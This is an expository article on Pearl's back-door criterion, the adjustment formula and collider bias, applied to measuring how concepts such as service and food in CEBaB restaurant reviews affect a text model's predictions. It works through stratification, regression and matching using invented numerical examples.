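# Back-door adjustment and the adjustment criterion for measuring how concepts in a text affect a model's predictions

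## Concepts, texts and predictions in a causal graph

Back-door adjustment is a statistical method for measuring how much one thing affects another when nobody has set the first at random. An analyst compares cases that are alike in certain other variables and averages the comparisons. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995), the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a rule for choosing those variables from a diagram of causes and effects. Epidemiologists and social scientists have since adopted these diagrams. The method also applies to models that read text. For example, if a model reads restaurant reviews and predicts how many stars each reviewer gave, an analyst can use the method to measure how much praise of the service raises the predicted rating.

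An obvious way to estimate how service affects a model's predictions is to average its predictions for reviews that praise the service and subtract the average for reviews that complain about it. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) includes this subtraction among the explanation methods it tests. But restaurants with good waiters often have good cooks too, so reviews that praise the service also praise the food more often, and part of the difference in averages is due to the food. A model that responded only to the food would still show a difference.

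The remedy is to compare reviews that agree about the food. But holding additional variables fixed can either remove bias or create it, depending on the variable. Given a causal graph, researchers can use Pearl's back-door criterion or the adjustment criterion of Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins to determine which variables to hold fixed.

### Concepts and the model

A *concept* is a property that a text conveys, such as the reviewer's opinion of the food or the writer's gender, treated as a variable with a few values. CEBaB, the collection of restaurant reviews that Abraham and colleagues built, has four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each is positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means that the review doesn't express an opinion on it. The *treatment concept*, T, is the one whose effect the analyst wants to measure; the word "treatment" comes from medical trials. X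 is the text, f is the *explained model*, f(X) is its prediction, and Y is the true label that the model learned to predict, here the star rating the reviewer gave. *Observational text data* are texts collected as people wrote them, with no one assigning the concepts at random.

Because each concept has three values, the effect of service on the rating can depend on which two values are compared. Praise for the service may raise the rating a lot compared with a complaint, but only a little compared with no mention of service. An effect is therefore always defined for a change from one value t to another value t′. Three values allow six such changes, so the four restaurant concepts allow 24. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) estimated the effects of all 24 on five models in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*.

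The outcome is the model's prediction f(X), not the label Y. Abraham and colleagues illustrate their data with a toy review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", which has an overall rating of four stars. If the waiter is friendly instead, the rating becomes five. The extra star reflects how people judge restaurants. A model trained on such ratings might change its prediction by more than a star, by less, or not at all, and we can only find out by examining its outputs.

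Once the model f is trained and fixed, a concept can change its prediction only by changing the text it receives. Anyone with access to the model can compute the prediction from the text exactly, but no one has a formula for how concepts affect the text, which depends on how people write.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the measure for image classifiers. It gives the hypothetical example of photographs in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together. Because of this correlation, many explanation methods would identify cars as a reason for the label "bicycle", even though editing the cars out would leave the classifier's output virtually unchanged.

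### Interventions and the concept effect

Structural causal models give "changing a concept" an exact meaning. Such a model has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and a background factor that stands for everything left out. In the restaurant case, one equation produces the opinion of the service, another produces the text from the four opinions and the writer's style and habits, and the last is f itself. The equations and the probabilities of the background factors make up the *data-generating process*. The *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops, but it leaves out the form and strength of the equations.

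An *intervention*, written do(T = t), replaces the equation for T with the constant t and leaves every other equation unchanged. Pearl (2009) defines the do-operator this way in *Causal inference in statistics*. In the graph, the intervention removes the arrows into T and keeps the arrows out of T.

This distinguishes two averages that are easy to confuse. E[f(X) | T = t] is the average prediction among reviews with the value t. E[f(X) | do(T = t)] is the average prediction if the same process had generated every review in the population with T set to t. Praise of the service in a review is evidence about the food, because the two tend to go together, but setting the service to "praised" is not, because it leaves the food's equation unchanged.

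The *concept effect* (in full the causal concept effect, CaCE) is the difference between two averages of the second kind:

CaCE(t → t′) = E[f(X) | do(T = t′)] − E[f(X) | do(T = t)]

Medical statisticians call this quantity the average treatment effect. If f returns a probability for each of the five star ratings, the effect is five numbers, each the change in one probability. Multiplying each change by its star value and adding the results gives the change in the expected rating.

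An average can hide a good deal. Rude service might cost a glowing review two stars and a scathing one nothing. The *individual concept effect* (ICaCE), which Abraham and colleagues introduced, concerns one given text x. In the version of Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, it is

ICaCE(x, t → t′) = E[f(X) | do(T = t′), ε] − f(x)

where ε stands for the background factors that produced x. The second term is simply the model's prediction for the text in hand. The first is its prediction for the *counterfactual text*, the text as it would have been had T taken the other value and everything in the background stayed the same.

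The two papers differ somewhat in what "everything" covers. Abraham and colleagues fix the state of affairs behind the review, meaning this person's evaluation of this restaurant. The same person could still word the review in several ways, so the expectation is taken over several possible texts. Toker and colleagues work with documents that a language model writes from specified equations, and they fix all the background factors, including the persona of the supposed author. They also remove the randomness in the language model's choice of words, so there is only one counterfactual text and the expectation reduces to one prediction.

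The average of the individual effects equals the concept effect only if it covers the whole population, with each text set first to t and then to t′. Abraham and colleagues average over pairs in which the concept changed from t to t′, so they include only texts that originally had the value t. If complaints about service are most common where the food is also bad, and the rating can change little when the food is bad, the two averages will differ.

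### Why access to the model is not enough

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Feder, Keith and colleagues, describes the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe the same unit both with and without the treatment. A patient, for example, either took the drug or did not. Text models remove half of this problem because we can run them on any text as often as we like. If we had a counterfactual text, we could get the counterfactual prediction immediately.

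The counterfactual text is missing, because nobody knows what the reviewer of the lobster would have written had the waiter been friendly. Replacing "rude" with "friendly" produces one candidate, but a contented customer might also have written a longer review or used a warmer tone throughout, and both could affect f's prediction. Gat and colleagues point out that the true counterfactual would require the complete data-generating process, which is unavailable for real texts. People and language models can write approximations by editing, but they introduce errors of their own. Collected reviews don't supply the missing text either, since pairs that differ only in a single concept are very rare.

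The individual effect is therefore very hard to estimate. The concept effect is easier because it requires only the right averages, which an analyst can compute from existing texts under suitable assumptions. The causal graph represents these assumptions.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Two variables can be associated in data even if neither affects the other. Whether they are associated depends on the paths between them in the causal graph. A path is any sequence of arrows joining the two variables, whichever way the arrows point. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) builds all paths from three patterns.

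In a *chain*, A → B → C, the middle variable passes on the effect of the first and is called a *mediator*. Service → review → predicted rating is a chain. A and C are associated, and holding B fixed removes the association. An analyst therefore cannot control for differences between reviews by holding the whole text fixed. Identical texts get identical predictions, so doing this would also remove the effect of the service.

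In a *fork*, A ← B → C, B is a common cause of A and C, called a *confounder*. Feder and colleagues describe a classifier that reads doctors' notes from several hospitals and predicts whether a patient has a condition. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how they write notes; some might open every note with the same boilerplate. The hospital is then a common cause of the boilerplate and the condition. The two are associated across all the notes, though neither affects the other, and the association disappears within a single hospital.

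A *collider* is a common effect, such as B in A → B ← C. A and C have no association through B unless B is held fixed. *Causal Diagrams* (Greenland and Pearl, 2017) gives a small arithmetical example that also applies to reviews. Let praise of the food and praise of the service be independent, each with a value of 0 or 1. Suppose a website sorts its reviews by how many of the two they praise. Every review on the page for a count of one praises either the food or the service but not both, so the sorting alone produces a perfect negative correlation between them. A researcher who downloads only that page has held the collider (the count) fixed, perhaps without noticing.

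Holding a *descendant* of a collider fixed, meaning any variable the collider affects, has the same effect, but weaker. If the website gives a "balanced review" badge to most reviews with a count of one and to few others, the two kinds of praise are again negatively related among reviews with badges.

A variable is a collider only with respect to a particular path. For example, the text of a review is a collider on the path food → review ← service, but a mediator on the path service → review → predicted rating.

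The general rule for longer paths follows from the three patterns. A set of variables Z *blocks* a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the path contains a variable that is not a collider on it, and that variable is in Z;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

A path that Z does not block is *open*. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it *d-separates* them (the d is for "directional"), and they are independent at every value of Z in any data that the graph can generate. Variables connected by an open path may be associated but need not be, because the dependencies along two open paths can cancel, as Greenland and Pearl note.

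Take the hospital notes again, with the boilerplate opening as the treatment concept. Two paths lead from it to the prediction:

boilerplate → note → prediction

boilerplate ← hospital → condition → note → prediction

The first path is a *causal path* because all its arrows lead from the treatment concept towards the prediction. It carries the effect that the analyst wants to measure. The second is a *back-door path* because it starts with an arrow into the treatment concept. It has no collider, so without any adjustment it is open and adds an association that isn't due to the effect of boilerplate. Holding the hospital fixed blocks the back-door path and leaves the causal path open, whereas holding the note fixed would block both.

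### The adjustment formula

For a suitable set Z, the *adjustment set*, the average under an intervention is equal to something an analyst can compute from observational data:

E[f(X) | do(T = t)] = Σ_z E[f(X) | T = t, Z = z] P(Z = z)

Adjustment groups the texts by their value of Z and, within each group, averages the model's predictions over the texts in which T has the value t. It then averages the group results, weighting each by the group's share of the whole collection. The concept effect is the result for t′ minus the result for t. The back-door criterion is one test of whether a set is suitable for adjustment.

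The plain average E[f(X) | T = t] and the adjustment formula are both weighted averages of the same group results, but their weights differ. The plain average weights each group by P(Z = z | T = t), its share of the texts that have the value t. These shares change with t whenever Z and T are associated, so the difference between the plain averages for two values of T also reflects the change in weights. The adjustment formula uses the same weights for both values.

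Suppose, with invented numbers, that two hospitals contribute 500 notes each, and that the model's average predicted probability of the condition is as follows.

| | Boilerplate opening | No boilerplate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.75 (400 notes) | 0.65 (100 notes) |
| Hospital B | 0.30 (100 notes) | 0.20 (400 notes) |

In each hospital, predictions average 0.10 higher for notes with the boilerplate. Without adjustment, predictions average 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.66 for notes with boilerplate and 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.29 for notes without it, a difference of 0.37. Most of that difference arises because hospital A sees more of the condition. Weighting the two hospitals equally, as in the formula, gives averages of 0.525 and 0.425, a difference of 0.10.

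The formula requires *overlap*, which means that every value of T under comparison must occur at every value of Z. If hospital A opened all its notes with boilerplate, the upper right cell of the table would be empty, and reweighting could not fill it.

Adjustment also requires the graph to be right, which the data alone cannot show. As Pearl stresses, the strong claims are the missing arrows, because each one rules out an effect, while an arrow only allows for an effect that may be zero. The hospital graph has no arrow from condition to boilerplate. If doctors were in fact more likely to use the template when a patient had the condition, there would be another path, boilerplate ← condition → note → prediction. Holding the hospital fixed would not block this path, so the figure of 0.10 would be wrong, and the error could not be detected from the table.

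Goyal and colleagues chose not to rely on adjustment for natural photographs because an analyst can hardly account for everything that confounds a concept with the image. Adjustment is more promising for a short restaurant review with four labelled concepts, but the analyst must still assume that no unlabelled factor confounds the concept with the text.

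## Restaurant reviews: which concepts the back-door criterion holds fixed

An analyst who wants to know how service affects a model's predictions could hold fixed the food, the ambiance, the noise, the star rating, the length of the review, or any combination of these. Pearl's back-door criterion is a test for such combinations. A set of variables Z passes if it meets two conditions:

- no variable in Z is a descendant of T;
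- Z blocks every path between T and the prediction that begins with an arrow into T.

Pearl gave this definition in his 1995 paper, following an earlier version from 1993, and included it in his book *Causality* (2000). The name comes from the blocking condition. An arrow pointing at T enters through the back door, while the effects of T leave by the front.

Statisticians already had a condition that makes adjustment valid, which Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin called ignorability in 1983. Each review would receive one prediction if its author had praised the service and possibly another if the author had complained. Ignorability requires that, among reviews with the same value of Z, these hypothetical predictions be independent of what the author actually wrote about the service. Few people can judge directly whether this holds, and Pearl describes the task as formidable in his 2009 survey.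 With a causal graph, the analyst makes smaller judgments, such as whether good food makes waiters friendlier, and then checks the paths mechanically.

Every set that satisfies the back-door criterion is suitable for adjustment, but Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012) point out in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* that some suitable sets don't satisfy it. Gat and colleagues note that they don't need the wider adjustment criterion for their graph of restaurant reviews.

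Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain the purpose of the conditions in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook. Adjustment should block the paths that carry spurious association, leave the causal paths alone, and open no new spurious paths. The blocking condition ensures that the back-door paths are blocked. The ban on descendants protects the causal paths, because a descendant of T may lie on one of them, as the text does. It also excludes variables such as the star rating, a common effect of service and food.

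### From the conditions to the formula

The adjustment formula follows from the two conditions in a few lines. Start by splitting the population into groups, or *strata*, that share a value of Z:

E[f(X) | do(T = t)] = Σ_z E[f(X) | do(T = t), Z = z] P(Z = z | do(T = t))

This is true of any Z, because an overall average is always the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. But both factors on the right describe a population in which someone has set T, and the analyst has data only from a population in which nobody has set T.

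The weights are the easier part. An intervention on T can change only T and its descendants, and Z contains none of these, so

P(Z = z | do(T = t)) = P(Z = z)

If every restaurant in the collection suddenly had friendly waiters, the share of reviews that praise the food would stay the same.

The group averages require the blocking condition. Imagine deleting all the arrows that leave T. The only paths that still connect T to the prediction are back-door paths. If Z blocks all of them, then T and the prediction are independent within each stratum of this reduced graph. So in the original population, the reviews in a stratum that happen to have T = t don't differ from the rest of the stratum in anything else that affects the prediction, apart from what T itself brings about. It then makes no difference whether we observe the value t or impose it:

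E[f(X) | do(T = t), Z = z] = E[f(X) | T = t, Z = z]

Substituting both equalities into the first line gives the adjustment formula.

The equality for the group averages holds within each stratum. As Pearl points out, the difference in group averages between two values of T within a stratum is therefore the correct effect for that stratum, and the weighting only combines these effects into one figure for the population. An analyst can also report the effects separately, such as the effect of service in reviews that praise the food and in reviews that criticise it.

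### The paths from service to the prediction

In the graph that Gat and colleagues draw for CEBaB, an unobserved variable U affects all four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. U could be the quality of the management or the mood of the customer. Each concept affects both the text and the star rating. Another unobserved variable, V, affects only the text and accounts for its style, syntax and length. The text alone determines the prediction. The graph has no arrow from one concept to another.

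The arrow between text and rating can point either way. A reviewer may choose the stars first and write to justify them, in which case the rating affects the text. If someone reads the finished review and then rates it, as the crowdworkers who labelled CEBaB did, the text affects the rating.

Gat and colleagues list the following paths from service to the prediction. Food and noise stand for any two of the three other concepts.

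| Path | Open with nothing held fixed? | Open when food, ambiance and noise are fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| service → text → prediction | yes | yes |
| service ← U → food → text → prediction | yes | no |
| service ← U → food → rating ← noise → text → prediction | no | no |
| service → rating ← food → text → prediction | no | no |
| service → rating ← food ← U → noise → text → prediction | no | no |
| service → rating → text → prediction (if the rating affects the text) | yes | yes |
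| service → rating ← text → prediction (if the text affects the rating) | no | no |

The direct path through the text is causal, and so is the path through the rating if reviewers choose their stars first. Both should stay open. The path service ← U → food → text → prediction creates confounding. Food is the middle of a chain on this path, so holding it fixed blocks the path. Similar paths run through ambiance and noise, so those concepts must be held fixed too. The rating is a collider on the remaining paths, which stay blocked unless we hold the rating fixed.

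The adjustment set for service is therefore {food, ambiance, noise}. The set excludes the rating because the rating is a descendant of service, and holding it fixed would open paths that are now blocked. By the same reasoning, the set for food is {service, ambiance, noise}. In this graph, the analyst holds every concept fixed except the one under study.

A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion without a list. Every path to the prediction passes through the text at the end. If a back-door path from service has a collider at the rating, it is blocked because the adjustment set contains neither the rating nor any of its descendants. If it has no collider there, the last concept on the path has an arrow leading to the text, either directly or through the rating. That concept is therefore not a collider on the path, and because it is in the adjustment set, the path is blocked.

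This argument doesn't depend on U being a single variable. Suppose instead that a manager affects service and food, while a chef affects food and noise (the kitchen is open to the dining room). Service and noise are then unrelated in the collection as a whole, because the path service ← manager → food ← chef → noise has a collider at food. Holding only food fixed would open this path. Among reviews that criticise the food, for example, evidence of a good manager is also evidence of a bad chef. Service would become associated with noise, and through noise with the prediction. Holding noise fixed as well blocks the path again. Adjusting for food alone would leave a bias, while adjusting for the full set of three concepts would not, so an analyst has to judge the set as a whole.

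### A worked example

To see how large the bias can be, take an invented collection of 1,000 reviews that deal only with food and service. Each concept is 1 if the review is positive about it and 0 if it is negative. Half the reviews praise the food. Of those, 80% also praise the service; of the reviews that criticise the food, 20% praise the service. The model's prediction is the probability of a favourable rating, and it averages

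0.1 + 0.2 × service + 0.5 × food

The true effect of service is thus 0.2. The analyst, who doesn't know this equation, has only the reviews and the model's outputs:

| | Service praised | Service criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Food praised | 0.8 (400 reviews) | 0.6 (100 reviews) |
| Food criticised | 0.3 (100 reviews) | 0.1 (400 reviews) |

Without adjustment, the average prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 for reviews that praise the service and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20 for those that criticise it. The raw difference is 0.50. Adjustment gives food the same weights on both sides:

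E[f(X) | do(service = 1)] = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

E[f(X) | do(service = 0)] = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

The difference is 0.20, which is the true effect.

The raw figure is wrong because it includes part of the effect of food. Food is praised in 80% of the reviews that praise the service and in 20% of those that don't, a gap of 0.6. Praise of the food raises the prediction by 0.5, so this gap adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to the raw difference, whatever the effect of service. If the model didn't respond to service at all, the raw difference would still be 0.30. If praise of the service *lowered* the prediction by 0.1, the raw difference would be +0.20, and the analyst would get the sign wrong.

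Raw differences also distort comparisons between concepts. The raw difference for food is 0.62, and its true effect is 0.50. The raw difference for service is about four-fifths of the one for food, but its true effect is two-fifths of food's.

Reversals of sign are well known in medicine. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give an example of 700 patients in which those who took a drug recovered more often than those who didn't among both men (93% against 87%) and women (73% against 69%), but less often overall. Most of the patients who took the drug were women, who had a lower recovery rate than men with or without it. Adjusting for sex gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it.

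### Why nobody needs to measure U

The analyst can ignore U, even though U is what makes food and service go together. Adjusting for U would also work, because the direct causes of T always satisfy the back-door criterion (every back-door path starts with an arrow from one of them), and U is the only direct cause of service in the graph. But U stands for whatever makes a restaurant visit go well or badly, and no collection of reviews records it.

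The analyst needs to block the paths from U to the prediction, and can do so at any point along them. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell illustrate this with a drug study. Socioeconomic status affects both a patient's weight and the choice to take the drug, and weight affects recovery. The researchers recorded weight but not socioeconomic status. Since status affects recovery only through weight, adjusting for weight is enough.

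The same can be shown algebraically for reviews. *Alternative Proof of the Back-Door Criterion* (2008) takes adjustment for the direct causes of the treatment as its starting point. Here that means adjustment for U:

E[f(X) | do(T = t)] = Σ_u E[f(X) | T = t, U = u] P(U = u)

Let Z be the other three concepts, and split each average on the right by the value of Z. The graph then allows two simplifications. Once T and Z are known, U tells us nothing further about the prediction, because U affects the text only through the concepts. And once U is known, T tells us nothing about Z, because U is the only thing that connects them. The expression becomes

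Σ_u Σ_z E[f(X) | T = t, Z = z] P(Z = z | U = u) P(U = u)

Summing over u turns the last two factors into P(Z = z). This gives the adjustment formula with Z, which does not contain U.

To check this, suppose half the restaurants in the worked example are well run and half are badly run. Of the reviews of well-run restaurants, 90% praise the food and 87.5% praise the service. For badly run restaurants, the figures are 10% and 12.5%. Within each group, praise for the food and praise for the service are independent. These percentages reproduce the four counts in the table exactly. When the service is praised, the model's average prediction is 0.75 for well-run restaurants and 0.35 for badly run ones, which average to 0.55. When the service is criticised, the predictions are 0.55 and 0.15, which average to 0.35. Adjusting for management therefore gives the same two averages as adjusting for food.

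Adjusting for any set that satisfies the criterion must give the same answer, because the average under an intervention is a fact about the population. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell suggest using this to test the graph. If an analyst has measured two such sets and adjusting for each gives a different answer in a large sample, the graph is wrong. This test isn't available for the restaurant reviews because U is unmeasured.

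That matters because the argument assumes no arrow runs from U directly to the text. Suppose U includes the reviewer's temperament, and cheerful people both judge waiters kindly and use a lot of exclamation marks. If exclamation marks affect the model's prediction, the path service ← temperament → text → prediction is open, and holding food, ambiance and noise fixed won't block it. We can't tell from the reviews alone whether such an arrow exists. An unmeasured U can produce any pattern of association among the four concepts, so no such pattern would count against the graph.

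### Stratification

The formula describes a whole population, but an analyst has a finite number of reviews. Pearl's derivation sets this problem aside by assuming a sample so large that chance variation doesn't matter, so an analyst still has to add confidence intervals. Reviews with the same four labels differ in their wording and so in the model's predictions for them. The analyst can reduce the resulting error by using more reviews, but not by running the model again on the same ones.

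*Stratification* applies the formula directly, as in the worked example. It assumes nothing about how the concepts combine to affect the prediction. The estimate is still right on average if, for example, service matters a great deal when the food is good and not at all when the food is bad. Apart from the graph, the method requires only overlap.

With real reviews, overlap is hard to achieve. Three other concepts with three values each make 27 strata, and the three values of service divide these into 81 cells. One of CEBaB's training sets has 1,463 texts, which would be about 18 per cell if they were spread evenly. But opinions about different aspects of a restaurant tend to be correlated, so a cell such as "good food, good ambiance, pleasantly quiet, terrible service" may hold very few reviews or none. A fifth concept with three values would triple the number of cells. The textbook *Causal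 Inference* (2024) discusses this problem as the curse of dimensionality.

An analyst who finds an empty cell has three options, each with a drawback. Merging "negative" with "unknown" fills more cells but no longer holds the concept fully fixed. Dropping the strata that lack one value of service limits the estimated effect to a narrower population. Estimating the missing average from other cells requires an assumption about how the cells are related.

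### Regression

*Regression* makes such an assumption by fitting an equation that predicts f(X) from the concepts. To obtain the concept effect, the analyst enters every review into the equation twice, once for each value of service, keeping its other concepts unchanged, and averages the differences between the two predictions. This is the adjustment formula with the fitted equation in place of the cell averages. Averaging over the reviews applies the weights P(Z = z) automatically, because each combination of concepts enters as often as it occurs in the collection.

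In the worked example, the predictions follow an additive equation, so a linear regression on service and food recovers the coefficients 0.2 and 0.5. An additive equation for CEBaB's four concepts needs nine coefficients (a constant and two for each concept) instead of 81 cell averages, so we can estimate the averages for empty cells from reviews in the others. Pearl therefore considers some equation of this kind necessary when there are many variables. But if the equation has the wrong form, the estimate will be wrong even with the right adjustment set and unlimited data.

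In another invented collection, half the reviews again praise the food. In those reviews, praise of the service raises the prediction by 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.8. In the others, the prediction is 0.1 whatever the review says about the service. The concept effect of service is the average of 0.4 and 0, or 0.2. If 90% of the reviews that praise the food also praise the service, against 50% of the others, a linear regression on service and food, fitted by least squares, gives a coefficient of only about 0.11 for service.

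The estimate falls short because of how least squares weights the strata. An additive equation estimates a single effect of service, and least squares gives more weight per review to strata in which service varies more. The reviews that criticise the food are split evenly on service, so they receive 74% of the weight although they make up half the collection. Adding the product of service and food to the equation solves the problem here, because the equation then fits all four cells exactly, and averaging the effect of service over the reviews gives 0.2. With many concepts and many products, however, the number of coefficients approaches the number of cells, and the analyst faces the same problem as with stratification.

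Abraham and colleagues include a regression of this kind in CEBaB and call it S-Learner. They train a logistic regression to predict the explained model's output from the concept labels, then change one label and record how the regression's output changes. The regression adds up the concepts' contributions in log-odds and converts the total to a probability. The effect of service on the probability can therefore differ between reviews, but only because of this conversion. S-Learner gives the same estimate for any two reviews with the same labels, even if their wording differs.

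### Exact matching

*Exact matching* compares individual reviews. For a review that criticises the service, the analyst looks for another that praises the service but matches the first on food, ambiance and noise, then subtracts one prediction from the other. The average of these differences estimates the effect. Comparing each review with all its possible partners gives the same result as stratification. Using one partner chosen at random gives the same result on average, but it varies more. Like stratification, exact matching needs no equation for the predictions.

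The estimated effect depends on which reviews are matched with a partner. In the collection where service counts only if the food is good, 300 reviews criticise the service, and only 50 of these praise the food. Matching those 300 gives an average effect of 0.067, while matching the 700 reviews that praise the service gives 0.257. Each figure is correct for the reviews it covers, but the concept effect is 0.2, which requires matching all 1,000 reviews. Gat and colleagues therefore match in both directions. For a review with a third value, such as one that doesn't mention the service, their estimator uses two substitutes, one for each value being compared.

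In CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues use exact matching as a baseline called Approx. It randomly picks an original review with the labels the counterfactual text should have and uses it to approximate that text. Classifiers supply the labels, so a match is exact only if the classifiers are right. Gat and colleagues used half of the 1,463 texts as candidates, an average of about nine for each of the 81 combinations of labels. They note that Approx may find no match. This makes a lack of overlap obvious, whereas a regression would still return a number without warning.

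When few reviews can serve as partners, each one is reused often. In the first worked example, 400 reviews praise both food and service, and only 100 others can be their partners. Each of those 100 is used four times on average, so a few odd reviews among them can shift the estimate. Averaging over several partners for each review makes the estimate vary less, and Gat and colleagues found that it improved every matching method they tried.

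Partners that agree on the concepts can still differ in style, the variable V in the graph. Gat and colleagues consider a model that has learned to predict low ratings for long texts. V has no connection with service in the graph, so in a large collection the partners are long as often as the reviews they stand in for, and the estimated concept effect is correct. In a small collection, the partners may be longer by chance, and the estimate then includes the effect of length. Matching on style as well removes this error without creating bias, provided the service had no influence on the style. An individual concept effect is harder to estimate because by definition it compares texts with the same V. Matching only on the concept labels could pair a terse complaint about a waiter with three cheerful paragraphs about an anniversary dinner.

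None of these methods can make up for a bad adjustment set. Pearl makes this point about propensity scores, a popular method that compares cases with the same estimated probability of receiving the treatment. The propensity score is only another way to compute the right-hand side of the adjustment formula. Pearl objects to the common advice to include as many pre-treatment variables as possible, because some of them increase the bias. If an analyst of restaurant reviews leaves out noise, stratification, regression and matching will all converge, as the number of reviews grows, on a figure that still includes part of the effect of noise.

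## Star ratings: how adjusting for an effect of the concept creates bias

The back-door criterion rules out adjusting for the star rating, because service affects it. An analyst worried about leaving something out may also hold the rating fixed, because it comes with every review, seems to measure the overall quality of the visit, and correlates with both the service and the model's prediction.

Statisticians call a variable *post-treatment* if the treatment may affect it. The rule of thumb is not to hold such variables fixed, and the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) credits this rule to papers by Cochran (1957) and Rosenbaum (1984). One reason is that a post-treatment variable may be a mediator, in which case holding it fixed removes part of the effect. Holding the star rating fixed creates bias even when the rating isn't a mediator and the model never sees it.

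### A model that ignores the service

In an invented set of 1,000 reviews, service and food are independent and each is positive half the time, so each of the four combinations has 250 reviews. A review gets a high rating with probability 0.9 if both concepts are positive, 0.5 if only one is, and 0.1 if neither is. The model predicts 1 if the food is positive and 0 if it is negative, so service has no effect on the prediction.

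Without adjustment, the analyst gets the right answer. Half the reviews praise the food whether or not they praise the service, so the average prediction is 0.5 on both sides. Splitting the reviews by rating gives a different result:

| | Service praised | Service criticised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rating | 0.64 (225 of 350 praise the food) | 0.83 (125 of 150) | −0.19 |
| Low rating | 0.17 (25 of 150) | 0.36 (125 of 350) | −0.19 |

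After we adjust for the rating, praise of the service appears to lower the prediction by 0.19. If a review has a high rating despite bad service, the food was probably good. If the service was good, we can infer less about the food from the high rating. Service and food are therefore negatively related among reviews with the same rating, even though they are independent in the whole collection.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* explains the problem another way, which it attributes to Frangakis and Rubin (2002). Each review has two possible ratings, one with good service and one with bad. Suppose that good service never lowers a rating. Then 300 of the 1,000 reviews would get a high rating either way, and 83% of these praise the food. Another 400 would get a high rating only with good service, and 50% of these praise the food. The high-rated reviews that criticise the service all come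 from the group of 300, while those that praise it come from both groups, so the analyst is comparing two different populations. The same happens in a medical trial if researchers study only survivors, because a treatment that keeps frail patients alive leaves a frailer group of survivors than no treatment does.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give a formula for this bias when the effects are additive. Applied to the reviews in one rating stratum, it is

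estimated effect = true effect + (effect of food on the prediction) × (difference in the share of reviews that praise the food)

Here that is 0 + 1 × (0.64 − 0.83) = −0.19. If food raised the prediction by only 0.5, the bias would be about −0.10. The size of the collection doesn't appear in the formula, so more reviews won't reduce the bias.

The sign depends on how the two concepts combine to produce the rating. If they are independent overall, the odds ratio between them among high-rated reviews is

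(p_both × p_neither) / (p_service only × p_food only)

where each p is the probability of a high rating for that combination. In the example this is (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36, and a value below 1 means a negative association. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the high-rated reviews would show no bias. But the low-rated reviews would then have a ratio of (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.44, so the adjusted estimate would still be wrong. Nguyen and a co-author (2016), in *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables*, derive conditions for the sign of collider bias.

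### From food to writing style

Holding food fixed as well as the rating removes the bias. Among high-rated reviews that praise the food, the prediction is 1 whatever they say about the service, and the other groups show no difference either. Holding the rating fixed opens the path service → rating ← food → text → prediction, and holding food fixed blocks it. The set {food, rating} therefore gives the right answer here, although it fails the back-door criterion. But including the rating has no benefit, because food alone gives the same answer with half as many strata.

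The repair requires a label for the other cause of the rating. Suppose that readers rate the finished reviews, as the crowdworkers did for CEBaB, and that tone affects their ratings. Half the reviews have a warm tone, independently of the service. Tone replaces food in the example, so the probabilities of a high rating are again 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model predicts 1 for a warm tone and 0 for a flat one. The table and the bias of −0.19 stay the same.

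This time, holding food, ambiance and noise fixed doesn't remove the bias, because tone still varies among reviews with the same labels. Adjusting for the rating opens the path service → rating ← text → prediction, and no labelled concept lies on that path. Holding the text fixed would block the path but would also remove the effect of service, so the only good option is to leave the rating out of the adjustment.

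The problem remains even if we remove the direct arrow from service to rating on the grounds that crowdworkers learn about the service only from the text. The sentence about the waiter and the tone of the other sentences are different parts of the text that both affect the rating, so they are still related among reviews with the same rating.

The same mistake can occur when a language model writes the counterfactual text. Gat and colleagues instruct the model to hold the confounding concepts fixed, and they warn that fixing colliders can produce incorrect counterfactuals. If the model were told to make the waiter friendly but keep the review at four stars, it might have to make the food worse to compensate. The change in the prediction would then include the effect of the worse food.

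### Collections selected by rating

A researcher can hold the rating fixed without including it in the analysis. If a website publishes only its high-rated reviews, a collection downloaded from it contains only reviews from the first row of the table. The unadjusted difference between reviews that praise the service and reviews that criticise it is then −0.19.

Elwert and Winship (2014), in *Endogenous Selection Bias*, treat controlling for a collider, stratifying on it and selecting cases by it as forms of the same error. In one of their examples, talent and beauty are unrelated in general but negatively related among successful Hollywood actors, because either can lead to success. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A structural approach to selection bias*, found the same structure in several biases that epidemiologists had described separately. In each case, researchers had conditioned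 on a common effect of two variables, where one was the treatment or a cause of it and the other was the outcome or a cause of it.

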